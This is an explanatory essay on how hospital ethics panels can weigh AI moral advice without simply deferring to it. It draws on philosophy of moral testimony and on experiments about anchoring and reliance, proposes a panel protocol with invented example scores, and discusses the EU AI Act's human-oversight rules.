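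AIs have advised real hospital committees on medical questions. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, two small models recommended cancer treatments before the specialists met. The models were instructed to follow the German clinical guideline first, then European and American ones. The specialists could compare each recommendation with the guideline, but an ethics panel has no comparable document that ranks a patient's chance of recovery against time spent waiting.

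### Reasons to listen

A panel member might remember a few dozen hard decisions, while a language model has been trained on a vast number of published cases, court rulings and philosophical arguments. The panel could learn from it that another hospital gave priority to patients who were more likely to recover, then abandoned the rule because some patients never reached the front of the queue. This is a good reason to consult an AI, but mainly as a source of facts and arguments, because knowing how a hundred committees ranked recovery against waiting time doesn't settle which ranking is right.

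Consistency is another possible advantage. Panels change members, get tired and forget what they decided last year, so they may treat similar patients differently. In principle, an AI could apply one standard to all of them. However, some current models change their answers when the question is reworded, and an AI that consistently applied a bad standard would repeat the same mistake with every patient.

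The AI also has no personal stake. A panel whose members work with the doctors involved should value that, but it should remember that the AI's developer or operator may have interests.

People also rate AI moral advice highly. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025), Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Fluent writing might explain such a result, but Meincke and colleagues tried to rule this out in their own comparison with the column. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model of style, and its advice still did as well as his.

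These ratings are reasonable evidence that the advice is worth reading, but much weaker evidence that it is right, because the raters had no independent way to check the answers either. A rater who already thinks that promises matter more than money will tend to give high marks to advice that agrees. Rating advice to a letter-writer also didn't commit the raters to anything, whereas a panel's verdict decides who gets a treatment.

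### An advisor that starts from the user's values

Giubilini and Savulescu (2018), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, propose an AI designed to give moral advice. They start from the philosophical idea of an ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows all the relevant facts and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. No human meets this description, but they argue that an AI could come closer to it. Unlike the ideal observer, their advisor would take its basic moral standards from the person using it. It would then work out what those standards imply, using more facts than the person could gather alone.

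If an AI helps someone who already knows what she values but has trouble applying it, this avoids the objection that a machine would be imposing its own morality. For instance, if she wants to give money where it prevents the most suffering, the remaining question is largely factual.

The ethics panel's difficulty is different because its members disagree about whether recovery or waiting matters more. An advisor that applied each member's own standards would probably give three members one answer and two the other. The panel could give the advisor the hospital's written policy instead, but if that policy ranked the two, the members would have much less to argue about. The advisor could still help by showing a member that her own standard has consequences she rejects. She could assess that argument herself without having to trust the advisor's verdict.

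### What deference leaves out

Philosophers discuss reliance on other people's moral verdicts under the heading of moral testimony. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills imagines a woman, Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking them through, Eleanor asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

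Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which Hills treats as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong and give one in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reasons herself, and reach the right conclusion in a similar case where the reasons differ slightly. Eleanor can do none of this about meat, so she would need to ask her friend again about leather. Hills contrasts this kind of trust with taking advice, where a person uses what she hears to help her make up her own mind.

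Sarah McGrath's *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009) identifies the troubling case more precisely. A panel member who accepts a doctor's word that the first patient is likely to recover is deferring about a medical fact, and nobody finds that strange. Pure moral deference is when she has all the relevant facts and still relies on someone else for the moral verdict. Many people find this odd, even though they rely on experts about almost everything else.

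One explanation, which McGrath explores in later work, is that we have no independent way to check who the moral experts are. A hospital can test an AI's forecasts by checking whether, of a hundred patients given a 70% chance of recovery, about 70 recover. But the panel can check the AI's moral claims only against its own or other people's existing moral judgments, which are what the dispute is about.

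The argument from understanding has a serious weakness when a decision affects other people. David Enoch, in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), argues that if deferring makes someone less likely to wrong others, then refusing to defer exposes those others to a needless risk. Suppose the panel knew that an AI reached the right verdict 90% of the time and its own members 70% of the time. The patients could fairly complain if the members ignored the AI in order to exercise their own understanding. This objection succeeds if the panel knows those percentages, but it has no way to obtain them for contested moral questions. McGrath's problem about checking is therefore a stronger objection to deference than Hills's point about understanding.

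A committee also owes an explanation to the people it decides about. A patient who is passed over is entitled to ask why someone who arrived later got the treatment. The answer "the AI recommended it" gives him no reasoning to dispute. If the committee instead says it gave priority to the patient more likely to recover, he might reply that it ignored this principle last month. Members who can't explain their verdict will also have trouble applying it to the next pair of patients.

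A human adviser vouches for what she says. Astobiza (2025), in *The Geometry of Language*, points out that a language model can write "I promise to deliver the results" without intending to do anything. A model that writes "I believe the first patient should have it" may likewise not be vouching for that claim. Its output could still be useful evidence, just as a thermometer's reading is useful even though the thermometer doesn't mean anything by it. But people trust thermometers because someone has tested them, and the panel has no such check on the model.

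### Who answers for the decision

If the panel wrongly refuses the second patient, its members may have to face his family, a lawsuit or their own regret, but the AI won't. Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm administers board meetings, told Birchall that "a bot cannot be held personally responsible in law". Bearing consequences gives people a reason to check their work and gives the patient someone to hold to account, although it can also make people too cautious and doesn't make their moral opinions correct.

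The greater danger may be that members feel less responsible because an AI took part. Tontrup and Sprigman tested this on individuals in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*. They gave each participant $10 to divide with a recipient. Participants could carry out the division themselves or have ChatGPT complete the transfer by telling the recipient a payment code, which made the experiment take much longer. About 35% chose to involve ChatGPT despite the delay, and they gave significantly less than the others.

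Participants with a more generous disposition were more likely to involve ChatGPT, and one would expect them to give more. This weakens the explanation that the people who chose the AI were simply those who already planned to give little. Participants who held the AI more responsible also used it more often. Tontrup and Sprigman ran a control condition in which an ordinary computer program replaced the AI under the same rules, to separate the effect of the AI's apparent responsibility from the effect of using a machine. They conclude that AI gives people an easy way to offload moral responsibility.

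The experiment involved small sums and people deciding alone. Members of an ethics panel have to defend their choices to one another, which should make it harder to shift responsibility to an AI. But being in a group already makes each member feel less responsible than she would alone, and refusing someone a treatment is far more unpleasant than keeping a few extra dollars. The risk is especially high when a board uses an AI to break a stalemate, because each side can tell itself that the AI decided, even though the AI can't be held accountable.

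### Ethicists, precedents and arguments

Defenders of AI advice can reply that committees already defer. Hospital panels listen to professional ethicists, and many follow their own earlier decisions without reopening the argument. If that is acceptable, it seems unfair to object only when the adviser is a machine.

The comparison with ethicists and precedents supports deferring to an AI less than it seems to. Members can ask an ethicist how she has advised on similar cases, and she risks her reputation when she answers. A precedent records what people with the authority to decide did. Even if their decision was only one of several reasonable choices, the panel has a reason to follow it, because doing so treats the next patient as the panel treated the last one. When the panel first hears an AI's recommendation, no one with that authority has acted on it, so consistency gives the panel no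 reason to follow it. If a panel follows its ethicist without being able to say why, Hills's objection applies to the ethicist too.

Panel members can assess a reason whatever its source. If an AI says they are counting the same harm twice, they can check whether they are, even if nobody vouches for the remark. Refusing to consider a good argument because a machine produced it would be a mistake, and in this case it could harm a patient.

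Checking an AI's argument can show whether it is sound, but not whether the AI left out a better argument for the other side. In Anthropic's experiment, a coin flip chose which side an agent would argue for. The agent argued honestly, and most of the analysts followed it. If an AI can argue well for either patient, the fact that it argues well for one is little evidence that this patient has the better claim. People may not even be responding to the arguments, since Krügel's participants followed advice about as often when it came without an argument.

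### The panel hears the AI twice

Suppose the AI tells the hospital panel only that the first patient should get the treatment. The members can't tell whether it has a better forecast of his recovery, gives less importance to waiting than they do, or has misread the file. If it has a better forecast, they should want to see it. If it ranks recovery above waiting, they have no record of tested moral verdicts to justify adopting its ranking. The recommendation might still be a reason to look at the case again, particularly if the AI usually agrees with the panel. But it isn't a sufficient reason to change a vote, and a member who changed hers because of it couldn't explain her decision to the second patient.

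Now suppose the AI gives an argument. It estimates that the treatment would cure six in ten patients like the first and four in ten like the second, so always choosing the patient with the better prognosis would produce about two more recoveries in every ten such decisions than always choosing the other. It adds that time spent waiting should count only when patients have similar prospects.

The members can examine each part of this argument. A specialist can check the two estimates against the hospital's records, and anyone can check the arithmetic. The claim about waiting is a moral principle, so they have to test it on other cases. A member might notice that a patient with a four-in-ten chance of recovery would never be treated if patients with better odds kept arriving. If the panel finds that unacceptable, it can reject the principle or limit it, for example by guaranteeing treatment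 after a certain wait. It might instead decide that two additional recoveries matter enough to accept the result.

If the members accept the argument after this, they can explain the verdict to the second patient in their own words and apply the principle to the next case. The fact that an AI suggested the argument then adds almost nothing to its weight. They still depend on the AI to some extent, because without it they might have thought of a different principle or none at all.

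The hardest case is one where the members have checked everything and still find the two claims equally strong. Drawing lots would give each patient an equal chance, and neither could complain that the panel had ranked his claim below the other's. If the panel let the AI's preference settle the matter instead, an AI that favored the patient more likely to recover would decide every such tie against the one who had waited longer.

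## How can a committee hear an AI's advice and still judge for itself?

A committee that wants to hear an AI's arguments without deferring to its verdict can control when the AI speaks, what it may say and how the members vote. Researchers have tested several such procedures, but mostly on people who decided alone about questions with correct answers. The case for the procedures they haven't tested rests on older research about human groups.

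| Procedure | Influence it mainly limits | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Members judge privately before the AI speaks | Informational | Individuals, factual tasks |
| The AI speaks last, or only on request | Informational | Individuals, factual and shopping tasks |
| The AI argues for every option | Informational | Individuals, factual tasks |
| The AI asks questions | Informational | Individuals, mostly factual tasks; groups dividing money |
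| A limit on how much the AI says | Both kinds | No direct test |
| A secret final vote | Normative | Inference from research on conformity |
| Two differently built models | Informational | Individuals, factual tasks |

### Answering before the AI speaks

If a committee member hears the AI's answer before forming her own, it can become her starting point, and she may adjust too little from it, which psychologists call anchoring. Writing down her judgment privately beforehand gives her her own starting point.

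*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of showing AI advice to 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before they saw it. When the AI reported a finding, the radiologists who saw its assessment from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. Answering first did not noticeably lengthen the work. But those eight radiologists hardly used the AI afterwards, and changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses.

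The order made little difference for findings that needed immediate care (67% and 65%), perhaps because the radiologists examined them more carefully. It made more difference for findings on which experts tend to disagree (73% and 64%). Ethics cases are usually both serious and contested, so it is hard to predict how much the order would matter on an ethics panel.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested the same procedure alongside two others. It analysed the answers of 199 people who were shown pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some people saw the suggestion immediately, while others had to answer first, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds. Such obstacles are called "cognitive forcing functions". According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for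 Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation; a doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64% of the time, and people who faced an obstacle followed it 48% of the time. The effects of the three obstacles did not differ significantly, so a short wait may work about as well as writing down one's own answer first.

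### What a first answer costs

The obstacles did not make people more accurate overall. They chose the right ingredient to replace 57% of the time with an obstacle and 56% without one. They did much better when the AI was wrong (27% compared with 8%), so they must have done worse when it was right, and the averages imply a fall from about 72% to about 67%. The radiologists showed a similar pattern on findings that experts usually agree about. Those who answered first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% compared with 96%), though with so few radiologists these differences could be chance.

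A procedure that protects people from bad advice can therefore also make them ignore good advice. When the advice is about meals or X-rays, researchers can count both effects and see which is larger. But if members of an ethics panel follow the AI less often after writing down their own views, nobody can say whether they have resisted bad arguments or missed good ones.

People who are sure of their first answer may be especially hard to persuade. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that higher confidence in a first answer was associated with lower odds of switching to the AI's answer (an odds ratio of 0.58), after controlling for which answers were correct. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which people discounted advice more the further it was from their initial judgment, although clinicians in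 another study moved toward an algorithm's estimates despite strong disagreement.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people examine its reasoning less. A chair could address this by asking members whose first answers matched the AI's to look for the weakest step in its argument, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment held to a first answer less firmly when they had written it on an erasable pad than when they had signed it. A panel could therefore collect unsigned scores on a scale instead of signed verdicts, which would leave members room to change their answers a little. This is an inference from an experiment on judging lines, where giving in to the group was always a mistake.

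### When the AI speaks, and how much

Letting the AI speak last keeps its framing out of most of the discussion. If it mentions survival rates only after the members have discussed both patients for half an hour, they have already decided for themselves what the case is about. The closest evidence comes from online shopping. In *First Impressions* (2026), people agreed more with an AI's summary of product reviews when they saw it before the reviews. When they saw it afterwards, it often didn't change anyone's opinion.

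If the AI speaks last, a fact that would have changed the discussion may come only after members have defended a position in front of colleagues. The AI also shouldn't have the last word before a vote, because then nobody can answer it. It would be better for the members to discuss the case, hear from the AI, and then discuss its argument before they decide.

If the panel consults the AI only on request, whoever makes the request gains some power. A chair who is losing the argument could ask for the AI's view when she expects it to support her. Members may also disagree about when they need it. For *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), 89 people chatted in groups of two to four and then judged at which point, if any, certain helpful messages should have appeared. When they reconsidered after seeing their peers' choices, they kept their original choices 85% of the time. The study measured preferences,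 not influence, and the chats were about research and planning. Still, if the panel set a rule in advance for when to consult the AI, members would not have to argue about the timing, and no one could time a request to help their own side.

No experiment has isolated the effect of limiting how much an AI says. A limit is worth trying because students in Nixon's teams felt less valued when the AI took up more of the conversation, and because a larger number of arguments can by itself move a group. A panel might allow the AI one page, then let it reply only to direct questions. But a tight limit favours points that can be stated briefly, such as a survival rate.

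A panel could also keep the AI out of the shared conversation and have it message each member privately. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, the AI's summaries, prompts and objections improved hiring decisions whether it sent them to the whole group or privately to each member. Private messages would let members pass on only the points they found worth repeating. However, colleagues can't check an argument they haven't seen, and if three members each repeated the AI's point, they would seem to have thought of it independently.

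### Arguments and questions instead of a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes "evaluative AI", which doesn't have to recommend anything. The person chooses a possible answer to examine, and the AI provides evidence for and against it. The AI would give the ethics panel the best case for and against treating each patient, and perhaps for and against drawing lots.

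The experimental results are mixed. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that people made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less when they received evidence for and against an answer than when they received a recommendation, though they also ignored good evidence slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement. Its system showed evidence only when people asked, and they made little use of it. A chair who reads every argument aloud would avoid that problem, but both experiments tested individuals making decisions that had correct answers.

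On moral questions, the procedure lets members see for themselves that the AI can argue well for either patient, an advantage these experiments couldn't measure. But if one patient's claim is much weaker, giving each claim half a page creates a false balance, making the two look closer in strength than they are.

An AI that asks questions reveals even less of a position. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people spotted logically flawed statements more accurately when an AI gave feedback as questions than when it explained the flaw. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), an AI's questions about its own suggestions encouraged people to reflect but reduced their trust in it (p = 0.032), perhaps because the questions exposed mistakes in its reasoning. A committee could reasonably count this lower trust as a benefit.

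*Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) describes an assistant for students debating climate change, which is partly a question of values. The assistant pressed them for evidence and raised counterarguments they had missed, but its instructions prevented it from making the decision.

An AI can still steer a group by asking questions. In the charity experiment, the women's fund lost the most with the facilitator that mainly asked questions. Asking "Who would benefit more?" or "Who has waited longer?" suggests what should matter. The panel could write a fixed list of questions and have the AI ask all of them in every case, which would at least make the emphasis visible and the same for every patient. But the AI then couldn't ask an unexpected question that a particular case needs.

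### Secret votes and second models

A secret final vote protects members from disapproval, which should help a junior member who disagrees with a senior doctor, or a member who doubts an AI that the chair plainly admires. It should do much less to reduce the AI's own influence, because people who heard an AI in Venerina's experiment gave nearly the same answers privately as aloud.

Secrecy also makes it easier to vote without a defensible reason, and the patient who loses is entitled to a reason. The panel can reduce this problem by voting first and then writing a joint explanation that at least the majority must accept. On a panel of five, secrecy is limited anyway, since a unanimous result reveals everyone's vote.

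Consulting two models from different developers helps guard against errors peculiar to one of them. Suppose each gives a bad recommendation in one case out of ten. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in one case out of 100. If each model shares half its errors with the other, both are wrong in five cases out of 100. Hewitt's experiment found that six models had similar effects on people's policy views, so a panel shouldn't treat agreement between two models as strong confirmation.

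Disagreement between AIs is more useful than agreement because it gives the panel two arguments to compare and shows that the case can reasonably go either way. But it can also confuse people. *More Isn't Always Better*, which tested individuals on factual predictions, found that people tended to follow AIs that agreed with one another, and that a nearly even split among five AIs undermined people's decisions.

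### A protocol for the hospital panel

The five members of the hospital panel could combine several of these procedures. Before the meeting, each member reads the file, privately scores the two claims from 0 (the second patient clearly has the better claim) to 100 (the first clearly does), and writes a sentence explaining the score. A secretary collects the scores under code letters and shows them to nobody.

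The members then discuss the case without the AI. After 20 minutes, the chair reads out a one-page argument that the secretary obtained from the AI beforehand. The members discuss it for another ten minutes, score the claims privately again, and vote in secret. Finally, they write down their reasons in their own words, and "the AI recommended it" doesn't count as a reason.

The following scores are invented.

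| Member | Score before the meeting | Score before the vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 25 |
| B | 35 | 55 |
| C | 40 | 40 |
| D | 65 | 70 |
| E | 80 | 75 |
| Average | 48 | 53 |

The average rose by only five points, but Member B crossed the middle of the scale, so the majority now favours the first patient instead of the second. Member B's written sentences may help explain the change, but they can't establish its cause, because she heard both her colleagues and the AI between the two scores, and people are bad at judging what influenced them.

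### Estimating the AI's effect over 40 cases

To find out what the AI adds, the panel needs similar cases that it decides without hearing the AI's argument. Suppose it decides 40 cases in a year. The secretary obtains the AI's argument for each case and seals it in an envelope. The chair opens 20 of the envelopes, chosen at random. In the other 20 cases, the chair leaves the envelope sealed and the members use the ten minutes saved for further discussion.

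The sealed arguments show which patient the AI favoured in the 20 cases the members judged without it, so the secretary can calculate how far the members' scores moved toward the AI's choice in all 40 cases. Because the members didn't hear the AI's argument in the sealed cases, any such movement there must come from something else, such as their own discussion. These results are also invented.

| Measure | AI heard (20 cases) | AI sealed (20 cases) | Difference | 95% interval |
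|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average movement toward the AI's side | 9 points | 2 points | 7 points | −1 to 15 |
| Verdicts for the AI's side | 14 (70%) | 10 (50%) | 20 percentage points | −10 to 50 |

The interval in the first row assumes that the panel's average movement varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard error of the difference is then 12 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 3.8 points, and the interval extends about two standard errors each way. The calculation treats each case as one observation because five members who have just talked to one another don't provide five independent observations. For the verdicts, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/20 + 0.5 × 0.5/20), or about 15 percentage points.

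After a year, the panel would have reason to suspect an effect but no proof, because the data would be compatible both with an AI that changes half of all verdicts and with one that has no effect. If the true effects were the ones in the table, the panel would need about 46 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect on scores, and about 90 of each kind for the effect on verdicts. At 40 cases a year, collecting them would take a little over two years for the scores and four and a half for the verdicts. Five hospitals using the same AI and protocol could pool their cases and have enough for both in a year.

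The estimate could also be too low. If the AI persuades the panel in March that waiting should count only between patients with similar prospects, the members may apply that principle in April to a case in which the envelope stays closed. The AI would then have influenced both sets of cases, making them look more alike. Comparing panels that use the AI with panels that never do would avoid this problem, but would take many more panels.

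A patient might object that a lottery decided whether the panel heard an argument in his favour. But as long as nobody knows whether the AI improves the panel's judgment, neither group of patients is clearly worse off. That wouldn't justify leaving medical facts to a lottery, so every file should contain the same information about both patients' prospects. A specialist should supply it, because a biased estimate from the AI would affect all 40 cases equally, and comparing the two groups wouldn't reveal the bias.

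The secretary should also count how often the AI sided with the patient who was more likely to recover. If it did so in 35 of the 40 cases, the panel would know that any influence it had was nearly always in the same direction.

### What to write down

To check an AI's influence later, a reviewer needs to know exactly what the panel asked and what the AI answered. The record of each case should name the model and its version, give the date, and include the full instructions, the documents the AI received and the complete text that the members saw. It should state who wrote the instructions and who could change them. It should also give the exact wording of the question, since some models' answers depend on whether "yes" means treating the patient or refusing to treat him.

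The record should also contain every answer the AI gave, including those the panel never saw. A secretary who asks three times and brings only the most convincing reply to the meeting has favored one side, perhaps without intending to. With the full record, an outsider could put the same question to the same model with the patients in the opposite order and see whether its recommendation changed, as long as the developer still offers that version.

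The record should also include the scores, the vote and the panel's reasons, but the code letters should be stored separately so that members can be candid. The climate assistant's designers logged how often students checked its claims against their sources. A panel could do the same for its members to see whether anyone checked the AI's figures.

### What human-oversight rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use, and Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including access to essential public services. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples. A system that sets priorities for a limited number of home-care hours is high-risk. So is a chatbot that gives an official tailored legal answers about one person's entitlement to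 care, even though the official decides. A tool that only summarises medical reports can be exempt if the official also reviews the relevant information.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) adds that a developer can't avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a human to take part. An AI built to advise a public hospital on which patient should get a scarce treatment would therefore probably be high-risk. A general chatbot would not be high-risk if its provider's intended purpose doesn't include such decisions. However, a hospital that adapts one to make them may take on a provider's duties. An AI that comments on research protocols or on a company's investments probably falls outside the list.

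None of these duties applies to a hospital panel yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act. The rules for uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. The Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and tell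 the people concerned that it is using the system in decisions about them. The second patient would therefore have to be told that an AI had a part in his case. Six months is short for an ethics panel, whose guidelines may stay in force for years, so the panel should keep its records for at least as long as the decisions they support remain in force.

Article 14 of the AI Act provides for the power to disregard an AI's output, but this adds little for a panel that votes, since it can always overrule its AI. Members have a harder time noticing when the AI has influenced them. The Act relies on awareness for that, even though warnings did not protect people who wrote with a biased assistant. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects the design and context that cause people to over-rely on a system. Article 14 does not require a committee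 to judge before it hears the AI, or to measure how much the AI changes its judgment.

Members' awareness of automation bias is also hard to inspect. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. It adds that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific rules. An inspector could learn more from a year of members' private scores, taken with and without the AI, than from a certificate that all five members attended a course on automation bias.
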